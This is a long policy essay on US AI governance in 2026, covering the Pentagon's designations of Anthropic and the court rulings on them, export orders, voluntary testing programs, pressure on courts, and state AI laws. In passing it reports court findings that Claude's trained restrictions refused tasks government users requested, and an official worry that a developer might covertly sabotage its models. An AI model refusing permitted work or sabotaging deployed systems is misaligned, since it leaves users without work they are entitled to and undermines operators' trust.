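The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the case about Section 3252, a military procurement law, and ruled on August 27.

Lin analyzed retaliation in two stages. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. She found that Amodei's public statements about military AI were protected, and the government did not dispute that its measures could deter speech. She relied largely on the officials' own words for evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael had tied the rising risk to the company's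 conduct in the press in his memo.

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The same two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared it for sensitive work. The theory about hidden changes also weakened the government's case, because a company willing to sabotage its models could do so whatever contract terms it accepted.

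The measures also went far beyond the alleged risk. A fear of sabotage in military systems does not explain a ban at the Treasury. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic, though he had never withdrawn that order. Officials also did not act as if the company were dangerous. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

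Lin found several other violations. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, which in her view did not describe a company that argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it. Lin also found that the government had violated due process by punishing Anthropic before giving it notice or a chance to respond.

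The judge rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority for his order to the agencies. She also said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Pentagon based its other designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies can challenge exclusions under that act only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

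| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the secretary must find | The step is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
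| Who must receive notice | Committees of Congress | The company, with a chance to respond; the secretary can delay this in an urgent case |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, 2–1 (September 25) |

The court had signaled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness," as Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that unpredictable models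 and a lack of trust might be reason enough to exclude a supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude to prevent uses the company opposes. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

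Lin drew a different conclusion from similar facts. She wrote that a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked to fix it. An unnamed Anthropic executive asked the question about the overseas operation but took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin also found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems.

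The legal outcome depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate." Katsas read it as skillfully operating or controlling something, which requires neither bad motives nor secrecy, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On Katsas's reading, restrictions a company imposes openly and for ethical reasons can still create a supply-chain risk if they stop a product from doing what the Pentagon wants.

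Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the same methods of interpretation as the majority, along with the act's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly qualify as a risk.

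Henderson has the better argument about consequences. Many software products have built-in limits, and many licenses forbid certain uses, so the majority's reading could turn an ordinary disagreement over terms into a security designation. Katsas has some support in the text, because the 2018 act covers "any person" while Section 3252 requires an adversary. Both courts could therefore be right, each about its own statute.

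Katsas's and Lin's views are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin was concerned with different speech, the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. On due process, Katsas found it sufficient that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then let the company contest it. Lin thought Anthropic had to have a chance to respond before it was excluded. She cited *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself had required notice before the government labeled a company a Chinese military company, unless the government could show a specific need for urgency.

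The government kept the narrower sanction. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The September ruling concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 act and did not uphold Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's order to contractors.

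On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department issued an order on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce usually controls foreign access to American technology through export-control law, which lets it tell a single company by letter that a particular product needs a license. It does not have to publish the letter. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from public comment and ordinary court review, though a company can still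 bring constitutional claims.

Security is a reasonable ground for restricting foreign access to some models. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and Anthropic itself had introduced the first Mythos model in April through a defensive cybersecurity program. A public rulemaking could take months and might reveal which abilities worry the government most.

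One objection to an order that covers a single company is that rivals with equally capable models can still serve the same foreign customers, unless they have received similar undisclosed orders. Anthropic was also suing the government at the time, so even a well-founded restriction could look like punishment. If Commerce published a threshold and applied it to every model with the same measured abilities, both companies and officials could more easily show whether a company had been singled out.

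### Voluntary commitments and new task forces

For the industry as a whole, the administration has preferred cooperation to binding rules. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary program for testing the most capable models. The agencies were to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models."

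A developer that joins the program can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer choose those partners together. In one respect the program goes further than California's SB 53, which does not give officials access to a model before its release. But Trump ruled out using the program as the basis for mandatory licenses or approvals, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

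In the same order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including by deploying AI agents. These prosecutions rest on existing laws against computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Such laws generally require intent, so they apply much more readily to a criminal who directs an agent at a target than to a developer that loses control of one during testing.

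On September 29, Trump signed another executive order, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name does not by itself give companies new duties. The White House announced an accord with AI companies the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

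Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). In November, the Justice Department created its own AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that this group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI enforcement and serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

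These measures differ greatly in their legal force:

| Measure | What it requires of companies | Who can enforce it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | Keep Claude out of Pentagon work | The Pentagon, subject to court review | Court rulings and filings |
| June order's testing program | Nothing, unless a company chooses to join | No one, beyond any agreement a company signs | The order, but not the classified tests |
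| September accord | Only what companies agreed to do | No dedicated enforcer | The White House's announcement |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing directly | It coordinates agencies | Trump's statement of its task |
| Justice Department task force | Obey existing federal law | Federal prosecutors, through the courts | Cases once prosecutors file them |

Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force. If a company breaks a safety promise it made to the public, the FTC or a state attorney general may be able to sue for deception, as long as the promise is specific enough to test. A private promise to the White House provides much weaker grounds for a lawsuit. Only officials would know the company had broken it, and they could overlook the breach or use it as leverage in another negotiation.

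The link between the Justice Department's task force and the Super Intelligence Force carries a similar risk. Since the 1970s, administrations have usually restricted White House contacts with prosecutors about particular companies and people. Without such limits, a company negotiating with one group could reasonably wonder whether its answers would affect how the other treats it. Agencies that deal with the same technology do have reason to coordinate, and there is no sign so far that the White House has used this coordination to steer a case.

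### Whether this shows weak checks

Much of this activity could also happen under strong democratic checks. Every government chooses its suppliers, and presidents of both parties have sought voluntary commitments from industry. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to Joe Biden in July 2023. That October, he invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. Preferring an accord to regulation is a policy choice that voters or a new Congress can reverse.

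Hegseth's order to contractors is different because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. The retaliation that Lin found would also breach a legal limit, though the appeals court's reading of the same dispute makes that conclusion less secure. Lin suspended these measures quickly, on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency order to restore them during the appeal.

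The speed of a court matters because a company loses business while it waits. Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year from customers who would drop it if the government blacklisted it. If a court intervenes after 27 days, the company loses about

$2 billion × 27/365 = $148 million.

The appeals court ruled 205 days after the Pentagon's notice to Anthropic. A wait that long would cost the company in this example about $1.12 billion even if it won, and it generally could not recover the lost business from the government. These figures are illustrative, but a company facing losses on this scale might accept a contract term it considers unsafe even before officials make any threat. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

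The evidence of favoritism toward other companies is weaker. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei wrote that the government disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its limits. But Hegseth's stated reason was that other suppliers did not raise Anthropic's objections. An outsider would have to compare the two companies' contracts and negotiations to tell whether the Pentagon gave OpenAI better terms, and no court has had a reason to do so.

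Congress was also supposed to act as a check on the use of Section 3252. The statute requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left this out, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Congress did not ask him for more information.

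## Courts' independence, their remedies and obedience to their orders

Judge Lin could protect Anthropic because she was free to rule against the president, had the legal power to suspend his ban, and could expect officials to obey. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Since 2025, senior officials have been openly hostile to federal judges, though there is little sign so far that this has changed the judges' rulings. The Supreme Court has narrowed the orders that lower courts can issue, and judges have found this administration in violation of their orders far more often than its recent predecessors. But courts can also weaken AI regulation when they use their powers fully, and assertive judges have created some of the largest obstacles to federal AI rules.

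### Pressure on judges

Federal judges serve for life unless the House impeaches them and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. Less than 100 days into Trump's second term, House Republicans had introduced resolutions to impeach six judges who ruled against his policies, according to The Fulcrum (2025). They had introduced none in 2017 and 2018, when Trump was also president and Republicans also controlled the House. LegiScan's *US HR1421* (2026) lists another impeachment resolution, from July 2026, against Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

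House Speaker Mike Johnson had called impeachment over rulings an "extreme measure," but in January 2026 he said of two judges that "extreme times call for extreme measures," according to Bloomberg Government's *Impeaching Judges Over Politics Will Damage Courts, Both Parties* (2026). Republicans accuse James Boasberg of wrongly helping to conceal a special counsel's search of senators' phone records, and Deborah Boardman of giving too light a sentence to a person who tried to kill Justice Brett Kavanaugh, Courthouse News reports. But Republican Senator John Cornyn said the right response to a bad ruling was an appeal, and Bloomberg Government's *Cornyn Bristles at Efforts to Impeach Judges Over Rulings* noted that the House had not moved any of the impeachment resolutions forward.

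Two law professors gave a Senate subcommittee different accounts of the precedents for impeaching judges. Vladeck (2026), in *Statement of Stephen I. Vladeck*, testified that the House has impeached 13 judges since the Senate acquitted Justice Samuel Chase in 1805, none of them for the substance of their rulings. Luther (2026), in *Impeachment*, classed four of the 15 judicial impeachments in American history, including Chase's, as cases of "abuse of official power." One of the four, James Peck, had jailed a lawyer for publishing criticism of a ruling. He did this by judicial order, so the line between a ruling and an abuse of power is less clear than Vladeck suggests. However, the Senate convicted none of the four.

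The Justice Department also filed a misconduct complaint against Boasberg in July 2025, alleging that he had told a closed meeting of judges that the administration might disregard court rulings. Jeffrey Sutton, the chief judge of a different appeals court and a George W. Bush appointee, dismissed the complaint in December. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial Misconduct Complaint Against Judge Boasberg Dismissed* (2026) reproduces much of his order. The department had cited an attachment as its evidence but never supplied it, even after the court said it was missing. Sutton added that the remark would have been normal at such a meeting, and that complaints about a judge's rulings belong in an appeal.

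Recorded threats to federal judges peaked in fiscal year 2023, before Trump's return to office. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) recorded 403 threats in fiscal year 2022, 630 in 2023, 509 in 2024 and 564 in 2025. It had recorded 347 by June 15, 2026, a pace of about 490 for the full fiscal year. The most serious cases seem to have grown faster than the total, however. "Security incidents of significant concern" rose 57 percent in the year to September 2025, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026).

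Two groups of researchers asked judges whether threats affect their work. NYU School of Law's *NYU's Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026) describes interviews with 34 federal judges: 16 Democratic nominees, 16 Republican nominees and two magistrate judges. One described spending nearly an hour considering a different ruling to protect the judge's family before issuing the one the law required. The Brennan Center interviewed 35 sitting and retired judges, and nearly all the sitting ones said that threats had not swayed them, according to Inkstick's *What's Driving Rising Threats Against US Judges?*. Judges have obvious reasons not to admit being swayed, even anonymously. Most of those in the Brennan study also worried that the marshals who protect them work for the Justice Department, a party to many of the most contentious cases.

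The administration and its allies reply, correctly, that criticizing judges is lawful and has a long history. House Democrats introduced articles of impeachment against Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito in 2024. Vladeck, who often criticizes judges himself, told the senators that judicial independence does not protect judges from criticism. A Justice Department spokesperson has complained of the "judiciary's descent into partisanship," according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Decries Executive Branch's Personal Attacks on Judiciary*. Vladeck objects to attacks that do not engage with a ruling at all. He cites the White House adviser Stephen Miller, who called rulings against the government a "judicial insurrection," and Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, who said his department was "at war" with the lower courts.

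This pressure matters most for AI enforcement in federal cases whose outcome the White House cares about. Congress cannot impeach state judges, who hear many of the suits that states bring under their own consumer and AI laws. The Democratic victory in November also makes the House very unlikely to impeach a judge before 2029 for ruling against Trump.

### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

A universal injunction is a court order that stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. In early 2025, three district judges issued such orders against Trump's directive denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. On June 27, 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the orders probably exceeded the judges' powers. It did not decide whether the directive was constitutional.

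Justice Barrett, for the majority, relied on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts roughly the remedies that English courts of equity used at the time. She wrote that those courts settled disputes between the parties before them and issued nothing like a universal injunction. A judge can therefore give each plaintiff complete relief but cannot go further just to help others. Other people may still benefit incidentally, as when one neighbor wins an order against loud music and the rest of the street becomes quieter too.

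Presidents of both parties had complained about universal injunctions because opponents of a policy could sue in several friendly courts and block it everywhere by winning once. The dissenters worried that without these injunctions, officials could lose case after case and still apply an unlawful policy to everyone who had not sued.

Something similar has happened in immigration law. By January 5, 2026, according to Vladeck, 309 of the 323 judges who had considered the administration's policy of detaining many immigrants without bond had ruled against it, but the government still applied it widely. A California judge, Sunshine Sykes, tried to settle the question for a nationwide class of detainees, and a Justice Department official insisted that her ruling was not binding. In March 2026 an appeals court held that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide,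 Thanawala (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*.

### An unlawful AI directive before and after the ruling

Suppose the president directs the Commerce Department to stop AI developers from publishing safety-test results without the department's approval, and no statute authorizes this. The directive covers 200 developers, and three of them sue.

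Before *CASA*, the three developers would have asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that they would probably win and that waiting would cause lasting harm. A judge who agreed could have suspended the directive for all 200 within weeks. The other 197 could then have published their results while the government appealed.

Today the same judge, on the same evidence, can normally protect only the three plaintiffs, or 1.5 percent of the developers. Some of the others probably hold federal contracts or need export licenses, and would rather not sue the government under their own names. A universal injunction would have protected them at no risk. To get wider protection now, the plaintiffs or their allies have to use one of the routes that *CASA* left open:

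| Route | Whom it could protect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Class action | All 200 developers | A judge must first find that their claims are similar enough to decide together, and the government can appeal |
| Asking the court to set aside the department's action | In practice, everyone | The challenge must target a final decision by an agency, because the law does not treat the president as one |
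| Suit by a state | The state, and sometimes everyone | The state must show an injury of its own |

Class actions can be fast. A New Hampshire judge provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the citizenship directive for all of them 13 days after *CASA*. But courts usually expect a class to have at least about 40 members. A directive aimed at the five largest AI developers would affect too few companies for a class action, although the five could sue together.

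The second route comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. In August 2024, a Texas judge used it to throw out the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements for the whole country. The justices did not decide in *CASA* whether the act allows such broad relief, and the Justice Department argues that it does not.

A state lawsuit could work unusually well in this example. California could argue that the directive deprives it of the model reports that SB 53 guarantees. If a judge protected those reports, developers would post them online, where people in every state could read them.

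*CASA* matters much less when the government targets one company, because an ordinary injunction protects everyone affected, as Lin's largely did for Anthropic. The ruling can also help AI regulation. If a future president wanted stricter rules, a single developer could not easily persuade one judge to block an enforcement policy for the entire industry.

### How often officials disobey

A court order has little effect if officials ignore it. Four groups have tried to count how often officials have done so since January 2025, and their totals differ because they count different things. The Washington Post counted lawsuits in which someone accused officials of defying a judge, according to The New Civil Rights Movement (2025). The Associated Press counted only lawsuits in which a district judge ruled that the administration was violating an order. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity"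 in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025) includes cases in which judges expressed concern about noncompliance, some of which ended in findings of contempt.

The fourth count covers habeas corpus cases, in which a detained person asks a judge to rule on whether their detention is lawful. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* includes a case only if officials did not fully comply with a specific order from a judge. Pompilio used an AI model, Claude, to write programs that searched court records for possible cases, and people then checked each one. *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026) gave the total that spring.

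| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2025 | Lawsuits with an accusation of defiance | About one-third of more than 160 with substantive rulings |
| Thanawala, May 2026 | Lawsuits in which a judge found a violation | 31, or about one in eight of those in which courts blocked a policy |
| Just Security, June 2026 | Cases in which a judge raised concerns | 34, plus at least 740 immigration habeas cases |
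| Roberts and colleagues, April 2026 | Habeas cases with an order not fully followed | More than 350 |

Thanawala's count is the best guide to disputes over policy, because it includes only violations found by a judge. Legal scholars and former judges told him they could recall at most a few violations over the full term of any other recent president. The habeas totals are harder to interpret, because Pompilio counts missed filings as well as prisoner transfers that defied an order, and the totals can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many orders were issued.

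The White House responds that it obeys "lawful court rulings" and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at the conservative Article III Project, told Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning." They are partly right, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. Of the judges who found violations, 22 were Democratic appointees and seven were Republican ones. But obeying only "lawful" rulings is not enough, because a party that thinks an order is wrong must normally obey it until a higher court suspends it, even if that party later wins on appeal.

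Most of these cases concern immigration, federal grants or layoffs. The one closest to AI enforcement involves the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders' use of algorithms. In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the administration to stop dismantling the bureau. An appeals court then allowed the bureau to lay off employees it had individually judged unnecessary, and within days it moved to dismiss about 1,500 people, close to 90 percent of its staff. According to Just Security, Jackson voiced concern that officials were "thumbing their nose at both this Court and the Court of Appeals." She later found that their refusal to request money for the bureau also violated her injunction. An agency that loses most of its staff or funding can bring few cases, whatever the law on algorithmic lending requires.

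### Why contempt works better against companies

A judge can hold those who disobey an order in contempt of court. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, usually by imposing a fine that grows each day, and rarely by jailing someone until they obey. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed penalty.

Companies that disobey court orders have good reason to fear both civil sanctions and criminal prosecution. In April 2025 a California federal judge found that Apple had willfully evaded an order to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. She immediately barred Apple from charging commissions on those purchases and referred the company to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt. The ban took effect without any decision by the executive branch, but a criminal case depended on the prosecutors. An AI company that ignored an injunction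 in a state consumer case would face similar sanctions, and state officers could help collect any money owed.

Contempt is much harder to use against federal officials. The Justice Department supplies the facts the judge needs and also represents the officials accused of disobeying. An agency would pay a fine with public money, and the government can argue that sovereign immunity, its general protection from being sued without its consent, forbids the fine. If the judge orders an arrest, the marshals have a legal duty to carry it out, but they answer to the attorney general. If federal prosecutors decline a criminal contempt case, the judge may appoint a private lawyer to bring it, but the president can pardon anyone convicted, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff who had defied a court order.

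In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo studied the history of contempt against federal agencies. He found that judges were willing to declare agencies in contempt but that higher courts almost always blocked the sanctions. The declarations still had some effect because officials and their lawyers wanted to avoid the shame.

Boasberg's case followed the same pattern. In March 2025 he ordered the administration to turn around planes taking migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes did not turn back. He later found probable cause for criminal contempt, but an appeals court ordered him to end the investigation, according to WRTV's *Trump administration defied federal court orders at least 31 times, review finds*. Shaming officials may also work less well now. Former judges told Thanawala that earlier administrations generally apologized when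 a judge confronted them, whereas this Justice Department has sometimes been combative.

These limits barely affect a suit by California against OpenAI. They matter if someone sues to make a federal agency carry out an AI statute or to stop an agency from punishing a company unlawfully. David Super, a Georgetown law professor, warned in Thanawala's article that respect for the law could break down across the country if the government no longer feels bound by it. There is no good evidence yet that AI companies have begun to treat court orders as optional.

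### Deference on national security

Courts can also leave the executive unchecked by choosing to defer to it, as they usually do on national security, where the government has more information and mistakes can be dangerous. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, it accepted the government's prediction that China might exploit Americans' data, without requiring proof that China had done so. The D.C. Circuit's majority was similarly reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon about Anthropic.

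Under a related rule, the presumption of regularity, judges assume that officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave, unless clear evidence shows otherwise. The rule can prevent a plaintiff from obtaining the internal documents that would show a different motive. Just Security found 90 cases in which judges distrusted information from the Trump administration. Judge Paul Friedman wrote in August 2025 that the president "may have forfeited the right" to the presumption. Just Security also counted 91 rulings that agencies acted arbitrarily, but these are weaker evidence of bad faith because agencies lose on that ground under every president.

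Judicial deference is especially important for AI because the government may base a restriction on classified tests of a model. The developer may never see the results, and the public certainly will not. A judge can examine secret evidence privately but, without an independent expert, may have trouble telling a real danger from a pretext. But if courts withdrew that deference, an agency with a sound safety case would have to produce more documents and spend longer in court because other officials had misled other judges.

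### What the Supreme Court took from regulators

Judges can also limit AI enforcement by reading agencies' powers narrowly. The Supreme Court has read those powers narrowly in three main lines of cases, none involving AI.

For 40 years, judges followed *Chevron* (1984) and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. If the FDA decided that a chatbot giving health advice was a medical device, for instance, it would have to persuade a judge that its reading of the statute was the best one, whereas a reasonable reading could once have been enough. Courts also don't have to defer to an agency that reads its own powers too narrowly, or to the FTC when it suggests that federal law displaces state AI laws.

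Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that a merely plausible reading of an old statute is not enough. Joe Biden's order that developers report their safety tests relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it, but opponents of a binding version would have had a serious argument that Congress never clearly authorized the regulation of AI models. The doctrine can restrain any president, and Chief Justice Roberts also invoked it against Trump's tariffs.

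The SEC fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury. The SEC can still punish companies that lie to investors about AI, but it now has to sue to impose a contested fraud penalty, which takes more time and staff. AT&T and Verizon soon used the ruling to challenge FCC fines. The ruling affects the FTC less, because that agency already has to go to court for most civil penalties.

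The Supreme Court's decisions weakening expert agencies do the most damage to new rules that stretch old statutes to cover AI. Because there is no comprehensive AI law, many federal rules would have to do this. The FTC's cases against false AI marketing, however, rest on a long-settled ban on deception, and they have continued. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) therefore overstates the decisions' effect when it argues that they handed "front-line AI decision-making" to the AI companies.

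Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the Court more credit. He thinks it is moving power to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible, and he agrees that the old system had become too complex to oversee. But he objects that the Court is dismantling expert government just as advanced AI requires more of it. He also notes that the justices still defer to agencies in some areas, such as environmental reviews, and that in 2025 they declined to revive an old doctrine that would have stopped Congress from delegating much of its power.

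None of the three lines of cases limits state attorneys general who enforce state laws in state courts. The cases will probably leave the states with a larger share of AI enforcement.

### How far the First Amendment limits AI laws

Free-speech challenges affect both federal and state laws. They particularly threaten transparency rules, because requiring a company to publish something compels it to speak. Courts are lenient when a business has to disclose plain facts about its own product, but much stricter when it has to give an opinion on a controversial subject.

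In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against two of the state's reporting requirements because the judges thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on contested speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies explain how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation.

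SB 53 is similar in that it makes developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. But California has a good argument that those risks concern physical harm and large-scale damage, and that the state takes no side on which opinions a chatbot should express. A court that accepted this argument would probably apply a more lenient test. If the court rejected it, the state would have to show that a narrower law could not protect the public. xAI's challenge to California's training-data law raises some of the same questions.

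Rules about what AI systems produce are harder to defend in court when they target political speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. But a technology law can survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the justices upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages, and states will cite that decision when they defend limits on chatbots for children.

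Laws that require safety tests or secure storage of model weights mostly regulate conduct, so they should be easier to defend against First Amendment challenges than disclosure laws. The First Amendment also protects AI companies that support regulation. Judge Lin relied on it to protect Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon, and weakening it to save disclosure laws could leave companies more exposed to retaliation.

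### Weak courts and assertive courts

A company may escape an AI rule because a court was too weak to enforce it or because a strong court struck it down. These losses have different remedies:

| What AI enforcement could lose | Cause | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A judge softens a ruling out of fear | Weak courts | Better protection for judges and prosecution of people who threaten them |
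| A federal agency ignores an order | Weak courts | Officials willing to comply, or pressure from Congress |
| An unlawful directive still binds those who have not sued | The Supreme Court's limits on lower courts | A statute allowing broader injunctions |
| A judge accepts a doubtful security claim | Courts' choice to defer | Closer review of the evidence |
| A federal rule falls for lack of clear authority | Assertive courts | A clearer statute |
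| An agency needs a jury trial to impose a fine | Assertive courts | More money and lawyers for trials, since Congress cannot remove the constitutional right |
| A transparency law violates the First Amendment | Assertive courts | A narrower law |

So far, court decisions limiting agencies' powers have probably constrained federal AI rules more than disobedience of court orders has. Those decisions apply to every agency that tries to stretch an old statute to cover AI, while the documented violations of court orders are concentrated in other fields. Courts are also supposed to rule against agencies that exceed their powers, even when the result is less regulation. But in demanding clear authorization, the Supreme Court assumes that Congress can supply it. If Congress rarely legislates, such rulings may in practice let companies decide AI policy instead of elected lawmakers.

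## Federal efforts to stop state AI enforcement

No federal statute broadly stops the states from enforcing their own AI laws, and a president cannot override a state law by executive order. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has backed lawsuits against state AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband money and proposed an FTC policy that treats some of those laws as preempted. By late November 2026 these efforts had not led a court to strike down a state AI law, although an appeals court had suspended one. Colorado had weakened its main AI law before any court ruled on it, while other states had passed new laws and sued OpenAI.

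### What protects the states

State attorneys general are the main public enforcers of AI-specific rules because the states wrote most of those rules. The president cannot fire or direct state attorneys general, and voters in 43 states elect theirs.

States can also sue in state courts, whose judges the president does not appoint. A company usually cannot move the case to federal court if the state sues under its own law. A state does not count as a citizen under the rule that lets federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states. If the company thinks federal law preempts the state's law, it normally has to argue this as a defense in state court. The U.S. Supreme Court can review the state courts' final decision on that question.

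The rule against commandeering also protects the states by barring the federal government from ordering them to make or enforce laws. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local sheriffs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because forbidding a legislature to pass a law is also commandeering. The federal government therefore cannot order California to repeal SB 53 or its attorney general to drop a case.

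The rule protects states best against a president who acts without Congress. Congress can still preempt state law by regulating private parties instead of giving orders to states, so a statute that freed AI developers from state testing requirements would probably be valid. Congress can also attach conditions to federal money, and courts can strike down state laws that violate the Constitution.

### What the December order has produced

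Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. He argued that state AI laws were creating 50 different regimes, forcing ideological bias into models and sometimes regulating businesses beyond a state's borders. The order does not displace any state law, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out. Trump instead gave federal agencies a series of tasks:

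| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| Publish a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished at the end of April |
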